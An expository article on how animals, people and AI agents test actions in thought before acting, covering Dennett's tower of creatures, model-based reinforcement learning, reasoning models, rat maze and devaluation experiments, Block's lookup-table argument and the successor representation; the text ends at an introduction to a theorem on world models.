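# Offline hypothesis testing with internal world models in AI agents

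## What does it mean to test an action in thought instead of carrying it out?

In offline hypothesis testing, an agent tries out an action internally before carrying it out. The agent may be an animal, a person, or a computer program that acts in a game, a building or a conversation. It represents a possible action, estimates how that action would turn out, and keeps or drops it based on the estimate. Each such test is called an internal trial. The usual alternative is trial and error, in which the agent acts and the result makes it more or less likely to do the same again.

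Several kinds of AI system seem to test actions in thought. Programs that play chess or Go search through possible moves before making one. Some robots and game-playing agents practise inside a world model, a component that predicts what follows from an action. Language models draft a solution and review it before they answer. An observer may not be able to tell whether all of these systems test anything, because an agent with a well-learned reflex also avoids the bad option. The answer depends on what counts as a test, and discussions of that usually start with a remark by a philosopher of science.

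### From Popper's theories to Dennett's creatures

Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that science advances by refuting its theories. No number of observations can prove a universal law, but a single genuine counterexample refutes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper (1968) wrote that scientists try to let their false theories "die in their stead", whereas the believer, "whether animal or man", perishes with his false beliefs.

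Popper's claim is narrower than the use later writers made of it. He was talking about theories that people have put into words, and the animal in his sentence perishes with its false beliefs. He did think that animals and scientists learn in the same way, by starting with a problem, trying a tentative solution, eliminating errors and arriving at a new problem. But he thought that eliminating errors through systematic criticism required a language that exists outside the body, since only a statement that someone has set down can be discussed.

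In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the evolution of minds as a tower in which each floor adds a better way of generating and testing behaviour, though he warns that this picture is outrageously oversimplified. Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination produce varied designs, and selection keeps the ones that work. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, learn during their own lives by trying one action after another and repeating whatever brought a positive signal. Popperian creatures test their options in their heads first, so they never carry out the stupidest ones. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools that others have made, especially words, which improve both the generating and the testing.

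Dennett remarks that Skinnerian learning is a good thing as long as none of the early errors kills you. Sorting options before acting removes that condition, but it requires a filter. He argues that any filter worth having amounts to an inner environment that contains plenty of information about the outer one. Without such information, a filter such as a coin toss would eliminate good options as often as bad ones.

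The inner environment does not have to resemble the world. Dennett uses flight simulators to illustrate testing in thought, since a pilot can crash one and walk away, but he warns that a simulator copies the real thing far more literally than a brain needs to. The inner environment can hold the information that touching a stove burns without anything in it being hot, as long as that information takes effect when the creature considers touching one. In Dennett's view, pilots who had only read a book about emergencies would be just as Popperian as those trained in a simulator, and far better off than pilots who learned by experimenting in the air.

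### How little Dennett asks, and what a stricter reading adds

A creature can reject an action in thought without simulating its results. Dennett's explanation of how this filter might work begins with bodily reactions. A creature contemplates an act, feels nausea, vertigo or fear, and doesn't carry it out. A crawling infant that has never fallen hangs back from a sheet of glass over a drop because of information it inherited through evolution. A rat that eats a new food and is then made sick by an experimenter's drug injection later avoids anything that looks and smells like that food. Neither has to picture falling or getting sick. Both filters are also wrong in these cases, since the glass would have held and the food was harmless.

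By this standard, Dennett counts mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and "even many invertebrates" as Popperian, because they use general information about their surroundings to sort options before acting. If purely Skinnerian creatures exist at all, he expects to find them among the simple invertebrates. He says Popperian creatures operate as if they had asked themselves what to think about next, but he cautions against assuming they can actually ask such a question.

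The rat is an awkward example for Dennett, because avoiding a food that was followed by sickness is a textbook case of conditioning, which defines the Skinnerian floor below. Dennett can reply that the aversion acts before the next bite, but so does every punished habit. A burned child, for example, is also reluctant before reaching out again. If that is enough for an internal trial, there is almost no difference between the Popperian floor and the Skinnerian one.

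The criterion can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, an agent is Popperian if information already inside it screens out bad options before it acts. The strong reading also requires the agent to represent what would follow from an option and to reject the option for that reason. *Some different ways to think*, which briefly restates Dennett's ladder, leans towards the strong reading when it describes Popperian creatures as able to learn "by trying things out in their heads".

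Dennett did not need the strong reading because he wanted to know where the power of brains comes from, and a gut reaction that keeps an infant from going off a cliff is part of the answer. For artificial agents, the weak reading is close to useless. Nearly every trained neural network satisfies it, because training adjusts the network until bad outputs become improbable. The strong reading at least distinguishes some agents from others. It requires a prediction, but not the replica of the world that Dennett warned against, since the prediction can be as simple as "fall, expensive repair".

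An internal trial in the strong sense has four parts:

- a candidate, which is an action or answer that the agent represents without yet carrying it out;
- a predicted outcome, which depends on the candidate and on the present situation;
- an evaluation of that outcome as better or worse;
- a choice that depends on the evaluation, so that a different prediction would have led to a different choice.

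Someone who rejects an act because the thought of it causes nausea has considered a candidate action, evaluated it and made a choice, but has not predicted an outcome. This counts as testing the action in thought only if the term doesn't require a prediction. It is just as important that the choice depend on the prediction. A program that computes an accurate forecast, prints it on a screen and then acts by habit has made a prediction without testing anything.

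### An example with numbers

Suppose two robots carry parts from a store to a workshop by a ramp, a corridor or a yard. Each delivery earns 10 points, minus 1 for each minute of travel. The ramp takes two minutes, the corridor four and the yard seven, so the trips are worth 8, 6 and 3 points. The first robot keeps a table of habits, with one number per route that reflects how past trips went. The second has a predictive model that takes a route and the current camera view and forecasts what will happen along the way. After a few hundred trips, both robots always take the ramp.

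One morning a pipe bursts and wets the ramp. A robot now falls there half the time, and a trip that ends in a fall scores −50.

| Route | Entry in the habit table | What the model predicts this morning | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 8 | arrives in two minutes or falls, with equal chances | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−50) = −21 |
| Corridor | 6 | arrives in four minutes | 6 |
| Yard | 3 | arrives in seven minutes | 3 |

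The robot with the model takes the corridor. The robot with the table keeps taking the ramp, since 8 is still its highest number, until it falls, which happens on the second crossing on average. Suppose it corrects its table after each trip using the rule new entry = old entry + 0.1 × (score − old entry). A safe crossing scores 8 and changes nothing. The first fall lowers the entry to 8 + 0.1 × (−58) = 2.2, which is below the corridor's 6. If the fall doesn't wreck the robot, it takes the corridor from then on, as the robot with the model did from the start.

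The second robot avoids falling because its camera showed the water and its model included the fact that wet ramps are slippery. If either piece of information were missing, the model would predict a score of 8 for the ramp, and this robot would fall too. An outdated model can also make the robot too cautious. If someone has coated the ramp with rubber, making the water harmless, but the model doesn't reflect this, the robot loses two points every wet morning. It never discovers the mistake because it never tries the ramp. An internal trial rejects an option based only on the model's prediction, whereas Popper's theories are rejected through open discussion or experiment, where evidence from the world can affect the result.

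A third robot has a table with separate entries for the dry ramp and the wet ramp. The wet-ramp entry is −21, either because the robot fell several times last winter or because its manufacturer set the value. This robot takes the corridor on the first wet morning without predicting anything. Like Dennett's infant at the edge of the glass, it is Popperian on the weak reading but acts by reflex on the strong one. An observer who saw only that morning's trip could not distinguish it from the robot with the model. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to introduce a change that no table entry covers, which is roughly what psychologists have done with rats.

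### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Engineers build most agents of this kind by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by acting and receiving scores. *Analogues of mental simulation and imagination in deep learning* (Hamrick, 2019), a DeepMind review, compares these methods with human imagination and defines the basic terms as functions. When the agent performs an action *a* in state *s* of the world, a transition function gives the next state, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), and a reward function gives the reward, *r* = *R*(*s*, *a*), a single number for how well the agent is doing. The policy is the rule that turns the state into an action, *a* = π(*s*), and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Often the agent observes only part of the state and has to infer the rest.

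Value is the total future reward that an agent expects from a situation. In the robots' case, one choice settles the whole trip, so reward and value hardly differ. They differ much more in chess, where almost every move earns nothing and the win arrives forty moves later, so the value of a position is a forecast of how the game will end. Value estimates also let a planner predict only a few moves with its model, then use the estimated value of the position it has reached instead of predicting the rest of the game.

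A model-free agent, such as the robot with the habit table, learns a policy or a set of values directly from reward, with no knowledge of *T* or *R*. A model-based agent learns those functions and uses them to work out what to do, which researchers call planning. The boundary between the two is not sharp. In actor-critic methods, one component (the critic) learns to forecast future reward and another (the actor) learns from those forecasts how to act. Researchers classify these methods as model-free because they have no transition model, but Hamrick describes them as "weakly model-based" in some sense because they contain a separate model of reward.

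An agent can use a world model at two times. In decision-time planning, it uses the model when choosing an action. For each candidate action *a*, it predicts the next state *s′*, adds the reward for the step to the estimated value of *s′*, and picks the candidate with the highest sum. The robot at the foot of the wet ramp uses the simplest version of this method. More elaborate versions simulate multiple action sequences and pick the best one, or run a tree search, which follows branching possibilities several moves deep and passes the estimated values back to the first move. According to Hamrick, tree search is the method behind superhuman play in Go.

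In imagination training, which Hamrick calls background planning, the agent uses its model during learning. The best-known scheme, Dyna, uses a world model to produce simulated experience in place of real experience. Suppose the robot with separate wet and dry entries has never touched a wet ramp but has a good model. Overnight, while it charges, it can simulate a thousand crossings and correct its table after each one, by the same rule it uses for real trips. By morning the entry for the wet ramp is about −21. When the pipe bursts, the robot only has to look up that number. It ruled out the bad option the night before, so it runs no test at the ramp. People may do something similar. Hamrick mentions mental practice, in which someone imagines throwing a ball and later throws it better. Developers can also combine the two uses by having an agent plan at decision time and then training a policy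 to imitate its plans.

### Language models that write before they answer

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write at length before answering. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. Since every token stays in the text the network takes in at the next step, the model can write down a wrong idea and drop it later. Longer chains take more test-time compute, which is the computation used on a question after training.

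A language model asked to find a whole number between 20 and 30 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5 might first propose 28 in its chain of thought. It might then calculate that 28 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, reject it, propose 23, confirm that 23 meets both conditions, and give that as its answer. This text contains every part of an internal trial, with the remainders serving as the predicted outcome, but it doesn't show that the answer depended on the check. A network that would have answered 23 immediately could produce the same text without using the check to choose its answer.

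When an agent tests an action in thought, the actions that matter are those with consequences outside the text, such as giving an answer that somebody will rely on or running a command on a computer. Technically, every token is also an action, with the network as the policy and the text so far as the state. The distinction matters in practice for language models that use tools, because they can run commands partway through their reasoning. If one of those commands deletes a file, the file is deleted even if the surrounding reasoning was tentative.

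In one respect, a chain of thought is closer to Popper's remark than anything a rat does, because it is recorded in language that can be reviewed, which Popper thought was necessary for criticism. In Dennett's tower, it would belong on the Gregorian floor, with creatures that think using borrowed words.

### Two meanings of "offline"

In "offline hypothesis testing", "offline" means detached from action, so any mistake during the trial occurs only in a prediction or a draft. This covers both the robot that hesitates at the ramp and the one that practises overnight. The word has a different meaning in "offline reinforcement learning", where an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded experience, such as a hospital's treatment records or the driving logs of a fleet of cars, and cannot try anything new while it learns.

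An agent can be offline in one sense and not the other. The robot with the habit table could fill in its table from a year of another robot's trip records, without moving. It would have learned offline, but it would still choose its actions without predicting their results. A robot with a model could instead gather all its experience by driving around and consult the model before each trip. Some developers combine the two by training a world model on recorded data, so that an agent can test its actions in the model. The forecasts are then only as good as the coverage of the records. If no robot in the logs ever drove onto a wet ramp, the model's predictions about wet ramps are guesses.

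## How did psychologists show that animals try out actions internally?

The idea that thinking works by running a model predates Dennett's tower of creatures. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, broke reasoning into three steps. A person translates some outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and then translates the new symbols back, for example by building a bridge to the finished design or by noticing that a prediction has come true. Using only symbols, the engineer learns roughly what she would have learned by building the bridge haphazardly and sending a train over it.

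Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, thought that physical devices could do this too. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it adds up oscillations of different frequencies so that the total follows the height of the tide. Craik defined a model as a physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates, meaning that it works the same way in the respects that matter at the time. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* used a model in a tank because it was cheaper and more convenient than a full-sized ship.

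Craik suggested that brains do the same. Sense organs translate events into patterns of nerve activity, these patterns set off others, and the result drives the muscles. An organism with a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best one and react to a danger before meeting it. He thought animals had a more limited version of this ability. He also warned that every model is an analogy and must break down somewhere, and admitted that there was little physiological evidence.

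Many experiments have looked for such a model in animals by introducing a change that the animals could not handle by habit alone. One dates from thirteen years before Craik wrote.

### Learning a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought that animals learned mazes by strengthening links between stimuli and responses. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, report that the favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard, with incoming sensations connected to outgoing movements. The American psychologist Edward Tolman thought instead that rats learned the maze's layout.

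In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran three groups of rats through a difficult maze once a day for 17 days. The first group found food at the end every day, the second never did, and the third found food only from day 11 on. After a single meal, the third group made so many fewer wrong turns that on day 12 it did as well as the first group, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. It then overtook the first group. The second group improved only a little over the 17 days, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. If learning required a reward, the third group would have started to improve only after day 11, at the same pace as the first group in its early days, as Ormrod (2008) explains in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*. Tolman called what the third group had learned in its first ten days latent learning, because nothing in the rats' behaviour had shown it.

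The speed of the change is hard to explain with a table of habits, in which the rat stores one number for each turn. After ten days without food in the maze, all the numbers would be zero. In the simplest scheme, the first meal would raise only the number for the last turn before the food, and each later day's run would raise the number for one turn further back. A rat that knows how the passages connect can use the food's location at every junction straight away. Some model-free methods update every turn in a run at once and would learn faster, but the run on day 11 still contained many wrong turns, and these methods would raise the numbers for those too.

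Psychology textbooks have often claimed more than this. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and listed their persistent errors, including the claims that the experiment proves learning needs no reinforcement and that a mental map is the only explanation. The rats that never got food in the maze still improved slightly, which suggests that something else, perhaps getting out of the maze, was rewarding them. Even on Tolman's reading, the experiment shows only that the rats had information about the maze, not that they stopped at a junction to consider each turn and compare where it led.

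Another result that Dolan and Dayan describe comes a little closer to showing that animals try out actions internally. Experimenters trained thirsty rats to press a lever, some for water and some for a sodium solution. Later they deprived the rats of salt and disconnected the lever. The rats that had worked for the sodium solution pressed more eagerly than the others. The salt had been irrelevant to them while they were thirsty, but they had evidently learned what the lever delivered, and this affected their behaviour once they needed salt.

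### Cognitive maps and the sunburst maze

Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948 for an animal's knowledge of where places are in relation to one another, but he had written about looking ahead long before. *Ambivalent Tolman* quotes an early passage in which a superior organism represents the results of an act, then the results of further behaviour, "and so on through a whole chain of successive representations", which is close to a description of tree search. However, Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that readers badly distort the 1948 article when they interpret it through later psychology.

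The article's best-known evidence was an experiment that Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish had published in 1946. Rats crossed a round table, entered an alley and followed a runway with several right-angled turns to a box of food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After five full runs, the experimenters blocked the alley and attached 18 new paths radiating from the table. Path 6 pointed almost exactly to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) ran to the end of path 6, and nine chose the next most popular one. Rats that had only learned a response should have taken one of the two paths beside the blocked alley, but fewer than one in ten did.

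Other laboratories have mostly failed to replicate this result. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, recounts how Gentry and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1947 with nearly the same maze. No rat took the shortcut, and 37.5% took the paths next to the blocked alley. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 47 experiments from 13 studies of rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects favoured the shortcut in 17% of the experiments, favoured a path next to the one they had trained on in 32%, and had no preference in 26%.

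The lamp could explain the original result, since a rat can run towards a light without knowing where anything is. Wilson and Wilson (2018), in *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, rebuilt the maze in virtual reality for human participants, who generally did not choose the shortcut without a distinctive cue near the goal. In Kim's table of their results, 20% of participants (four people) took it with the lamp in place and 5% (one person) took it under diffuse light. These numbers are small, and Duvelle and Grieves don't think the lamp explains the original result, because rats in later experiments rarely followed it. They also found no other single flaw that explains the result.

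The scoring matters more for the question of whether the rats tried out paths internally. Tolman's team recorded a choice only when a rat reached the end of a path, which took three and a half minutes on average. By then every rat had gone around the edge of the table at least once and tentatively explored more than one path, so even the rats that chose path 6 had done some of their testing physically.

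The sunburst maze, on its own, is poor evidence that rats work out a route before taking it, but this doesn't refute cognitive maps in general. Kim mentions that Harten and colleagues showed in 2020 that bats can fly home by new, straight routes, although an unnoticed landmark may have guided them.

### Making the reward worthless

Mazes have a drawback that no replication can remove. An experimenter can hardly control everything an animal sees and smells while it moves around, and animals may have special machinery for finding their way that says little about how they choose in general. Researchers therefore turned to levers. In a method called outcome devaluation, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used in an influential experiment in 1981, the procedure has three stages:

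1. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular kind of food pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the rat sick after it eats those pellets, until it refuses them.
3. The rat gets the lever back, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The third stage must be run without pellets. If they still arrived, the rat could learn press by press that the lever now brings something nasty. Without them, it can only work this out by combining two facts it learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that the pellets are disgusting. No press has ever led to sickness, so a table of habits would still give pressing a high value. A rat that presses less must therefore have used its knowledge of what the lever produces.

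This avoids the problem with Dennett's poisoned rat, whose aversion was to the food itself and might have been plain conditioning. Here the rat holds back from an action that never harmed it. Adams and Dickinson also controlled for the possibility that sickness simply makes rats sluggish. All their rats received a second kind of pellet whether or not they pressed, and the comparison group got sick on that kind instead. Both groups had been ill, but the rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they worked for pressed less.

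Dolan and Dayan call an action goal-directed if the animal both knows what the action leads to and wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Devaluation changes how much the animal wants the outcome. Experimenters can also change what the action leads to, by delivering the same food whether or not the animal presses. A goal-directed animal then presses less, because pressing no longer affects whether it gets the food.

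Adams found that the effect of devaluation depended on the amount of training. Rats that had earned about 100 pellets slowed down after devaluation, but those that had earned about 500 kept pressing for food they would no longer eat. Researchers call this behaviour a habit. Overtraining therefore lets researchers compare behaviour with and without sensitivity to the outcome, using the same animal, lever and food. Most tests of animal thought lack this comparison. The result also means that nobody can classify a species, or even an individual, as one that tests its actions, because a rat may consider the consequences of pressing in its first week and ignore them in its third.

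Brain damage can shift the balance in either direction. Rats with lesions in the prelimbic part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive to devaluation even after brief training, whereas rats with lesions in the neighbouring infralimbic part remain sensitive after long training. Dolan and Dayan infer from this that both kinds of control probably run side by side and compete. Training has much the same effect in people. In an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, participants with little training responded to devaluation, but those with extensive training did not.

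The rat may well stop pressing because the lever reminds it of the pellet, the pellet evokes disgust, and the disgust suppresses the press. This would still count as an internal trial, which requires only a predicted outcome and an evaluation that decides the choice. Alternatively, the animal might have lost interest in working at all. Valentin and colleagues ruled this out in people by teaching them two actions for two foods and then feeding them one of the foods until they wanted no more. Participants cut back on the action that had earned that food. Devaluation doesn't show how far ahead an animal can look, because the outcome is only one step away.

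### The two-step task

In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task that lets researchers measure on every trial whether people look two steps ahead. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to a first pair of pictures 70% of the time and a second pair 30% of the time. Option B has the reverse probabilities. The participant then picks one picture from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. Each picture has its own chance of paying, and these chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

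Trials with a rare transition help distinguish the two kinds of learner. Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the second pair, which A rarely leads to, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick A again because that choice was rewarded. A learner that knows the transition probabilities becomes more likely to pick B, because the win makes the second pair more attractive and B is more likely to lead there.

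Suppose the participant expected each pair to give a reward 40% of the time, so that A and B looked equally good. The win then raises the estimate for the second pair to 50%. The forecast for A becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, and the forecast for B becomes 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.47. The planner therefore switches to B, which it did not try on the last trial. After a loss, the pattern reverses, as the table shows.

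| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | repeat the first choice | repeat the first choice |
| Usual transition, loss | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, win | repeat the first choice | switch |
| Rare transition, loss | switch | repeat the first choice |

The participants' choices showed both patterns. A win made them more likely overall to repeat their first choice, as in the model-free column, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been usual or rare, as in the model-based column. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two kinds of control. Because the task measures each person's mixture, hundreds of later studies used it, and other groups adapted it for rats and mice.

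Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in 2015 that a learner can produce the model-based pattern without a model. Its table could have separate entries for different recent histories, such as "the last win came from the second pair". By trial and error, it can learn that B is the better choice in that situation and that A is the better choice after a win from the first pair. It will then switch after a rare win just as a planner does, without predicting where B leads. The robot with separate entries for the wet and the dry ramp works the same way. Successor representations, which store where each choice tends to lead, are also halfway between habit and planning.

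Such a table takes a lot of practice to fill in, so the objection is strongest against the animal versions, where training lasts for weeks, and weaker for people, who play a couple of hundred trials after reading the instructions. The human results have a different problem. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that participants who received clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. They also reported that people who misunderstand the task can appear to mix planning and habit when they are in fact planning with a wrong model, so the same choices can come from either a sophisticated habit or a mistaken plan.

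### Looking both ways at a junction

Behaviour alone may not show whether animals try out actions internally, so researchers have also looked for the internal trial itself. Rats at a junction sometimes stop and look back and forth between the branches, which psychologists have called vicarious trial and error since the 1930s. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that do this more learn better, that it becomes rarer with training, and that damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation, abolishes it. These findings fit the idea that rats compare the branches in their heads until the choice becomes habitual.

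The rat's head turning doesn't show what it is representing, so the behavior also fits a simpler explanation. A rat with two equally strong habits would dither between them until one got stronger.

Researchers can check this by recording from the hippocampus, which contains place cells that each fire mainly when the animal is in a certain spot. By recording many of these cells at once, they can work out which location the firing represents. This is usually the rat's actual location. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded rats in a maze made of several T-junctions. *Arbitrating between planning and habit in naturalistic environments* (Mugan and MacIver, 2019) reproduces an example. While the rat paused at the choice point, the represented location moved ahead of it along the track, all within half a second.

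The sweep is much better evidence than the pause because it reveals a candidate path that the rat had not yet taken. But it does not show that the rat evaluated what lay at the end of the path or that its choice depended on the result, and an internal trial includes both.

Mugan and MacIver used a simulation to study when such pauses would be worth the time. A simulated prey animal had to reach a refuge on a grid of 15 by 15 squares while a faster predator chased it. It could act out of habit, repeating action sequences that had worked before, or plan by simulating 5,000 future states. Habit did as well as planning in nearly empty and in very cluttered surroundings, where only a few escape routes ever succeeded. With a medium amount of clutter, planning did far better. A prey that planned only when leaving sheltered squares for exposed ones spent 75 to 85% of its time on habit, and its survival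 rate was only 9% below that of one that planned throughout. This would explain why animals hesitate at some junctions and not at others, but the simulation doesn't show that rats plan.

### Does replay guide the next choice?

When a rat stands still, its place cells sometimes fire in a sequence that traces a whole path in a fraction of a second, which is called hippocampal replay. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded replay in rats in an open arena with many food wells. The rats had to alternate between a home well, which stayed the same through a session, and wells they could not predict. Just before a rat ran home, the sequences tended to trace a path from its current position to the home well, even when it had not run home from there before. The rat then tended to follow a similar path.

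Replay also helps to store experiences. It occurs during sleep, and after a reward it often runs backwards along the path just taken, which is more useful for storage than for choosing where to go. A theory that Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw published in 2018 covers both uses. In their model, each replay updates the stored value of an action, and the brain favours the updates that would most improve future choices. The rat would then resemble the robot that practises crossings overnight, because much of its replay would be imagination training between actions rather than a test of the next move.

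Several experiments have since found that replay does not always match a rat's next choice. Carey and colleagues (2019) put food in one arm of a maze and water in the other, and deprived rats of one or the other on alternate days. The rats went for whatever they lacked, but their replay favoured the opposite arm. Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that replay favoured places where the rat had found reward in the past and places it had not visited recently, with no consistent relation to where it went next. In 2025 Mallory, Widloski and Foster reported that for about three seconds after a rat stops, replay avoids the path it has just taken. Their model explained this by fatigue in the cells that had just fired. If so, some replays point forward only because the cells for the path behind are fatigued.

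Other results still favour planning. Widloski and Foster (2022) moved barriers in an arena and found that replayed paths soon bent around the new layout, as expected if the sequences come from an up-to-date model of the space. When Jadhav and colleagues (2012) interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany replay in awake rats, the animals had trouble learning a task that required them to remember where they had just been. But interrupting a burst stops memory storage as well as any planning. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change which path a replay traces, for example from the left arm of the maze to the right, and see whether the rat then turns right.

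## Can behaviour alone show that an agent tests its options?

The rats in the devaluation experiments pressed the lever less after the pellet had made them sick. A table of habits would have had no entry for this, but a larger table could have included the rule "when that pellet has made you sick, press less". A rat born with that rule would have behaved the same way without predicting anything. More generally, any planner makes a finite set of choices in a finite set of situations, so a large enough table can hold them all.

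### A machine with every answer stored

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined a team of programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party replies sensibly. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each further remark, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with everything typed so far and picks again. It has a sensible reply to everything, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its replies, including any clever puns.

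A second version stores the conversations as a tree, with one reply beneath each remark the judge might make. The tree resembles a chess program's search tree, but Block's machine just follows the branch that matches the judge's words, without comparing the options.

If Block is right, two systems can have the same actual and potential behaviour while only one of them thinks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes his example and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument may save a behavioural definition of intelligence, but it doesn't help with internal trials, which are inner processes by definition.

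The argument does not show that any real agent could be such a table. Block considers the objection that the machine is impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and a conversation runs at 100 sentences an hour, the programmers would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. But its size does matter to someone who wants to know how a particular robot works.

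A building with 40 doors, each of which may be open or locked on a given morning, has 2⁴⁰ possible arrangements, about 1.1 trillion. A robot that plans its route needs a floor plan, a list of the open doors and a search procedure, while one that looks its route up needs a table with an entry for every arrangement. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even an optimally compressed table keeps growing with the number of entries, so it eventually takes a longer program than computing the answers does. If a robot has room for a million entries and still finds the best route through randomly drawn arrangements, it isn't looking up each arrangement separately.

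Somebody also has to fill the table, either by running a planner on every arrangement or by letting robots move through the building by trial and error a trillion times. In Block's story the programmers do this work. The options are still tested, but earlier or by someone else, much as a robot that practises overnight has finished its testing by morning.

New situations are harder for the lookup table. Block concedes that a machine with last year's recordings could not discuss the latest news from the Middle East, but adds that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. That defence doesn't cover a robot that fails to open a newly built door, because the robot, unlike the castaway, can inspect what is new.

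This evidence counts against a lookup table only if the observer knows how much the agent can store and which situations it has already met. Those are facts about the agent's internals and history, not its behaviour in the test. Block made a similar point about a proposal to call a machine intelligent only if it answers sensibly without a search that grows unmanageably large. He replied that anyone who adds that condition is no longer judging by behaviour alone. Even if the observer can rule out a table with one entry per situation, many compact shortcuts that fall short of planning remain possible.

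### The successor representation

One such shortcut is the successor representation, which stores how often an agent can expect to visit each place from its current one, counting later visits for less. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) study it as a less computationally demanding substitute for planning that the brain might use.

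The formula follows from the definition of value. Let *r* be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let *T* hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The values of all the states are then

*V* = *r* + γ*Tr* + γ²*T*²*r* + … = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*r* = *Mr*.

*I* counts the present state once, *T* covers the next step, *T*² the one after, and so on. As *Reward Bases* explains, an agent that stores the successor matrix *M* can recompute every value as soon as a reward changes. A habit table stores only the final values *V*, whereas a planner stores the one-step transitions *T* and works out their long-run consequences when it needs them.

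A maze with four states shows the difference. From a junction, the agent can go to a left room or a right room. The left room leads only to a pantry with food worth 10. The right room has food worth 4. Trips end in the pantry or the right room, and γ is 0.9. To compare its options at the junction, the agent keeps a row of *M* for each.

| Option at the junction | Junction | Left room | Right room | Pantry | Forecast value |
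|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

The agent goes left. An experimenter then empties the pantry, carries the agent there to see the bare shelves, and returns it to the junction. The agent sets the pantry's reward to 0, so its forecast for going left drops to 0.81 × 0 = 0, and it goes right on its first try. An agent with a habit table still has 8.1 stored for going left, so it walks to the empty pantry.

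In a second experiment, the pantry is full again but the experimenter bricks up the door to it. She puts the agent in the left room, where it finds the door gone, and then returns it to the junction. The agent can correct the row that starts from the left room, but the row for going left from the junction still holds 0.81 for the pantry, because the agent corrects that row only by making the trip from the junction. It therefore goes left and gets nothing. A planner stores "junction to left room" and "left room to pantry" as separate facts. With the second fact gone, it computes 0 for left and 3.6 for right, so after either change it goes right.

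The successor agent is a borderline case of internal trial. It has all four parts of an internal trial, but its forecast combines current rewards with paths learned in the past. It would also pass an ordinary devaluation test, so passing that test can show that an animal uses knowledge of outcomes, but not that it works out step by step how to reach them.

Psychologists can test people with both changes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment in which participants first saw two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. They then saw the sequences again from the second stimulus on, with either the rewards or the third stimuli swapped. Finally, they chose between the two starting stimuli, which they had not seen since the change. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues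 found that people have trouble when the transitions change, as a successor agent would.

Changing a path doesn't show whether an agent tests its options either. Russek and colleagues propose two repairs for the successor agent. One recomputes *M* at the moment of choice, which is close to planning. The other corrects *M* between trips by replaying stored experience. An agent with the second repair, left alone for an hour after seeing the bricked-up door, can turn right at the junction without having to work anything out when it gets there.

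### What a general agent must know

Each shortcut so far has failed in some situation. An agent that succeeded at a wide enough range of tasks might not be able to rely on shortcuts at all. By contrast, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without any inner representation, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) challenge his claim with a theorem in *General agents contain world models*.

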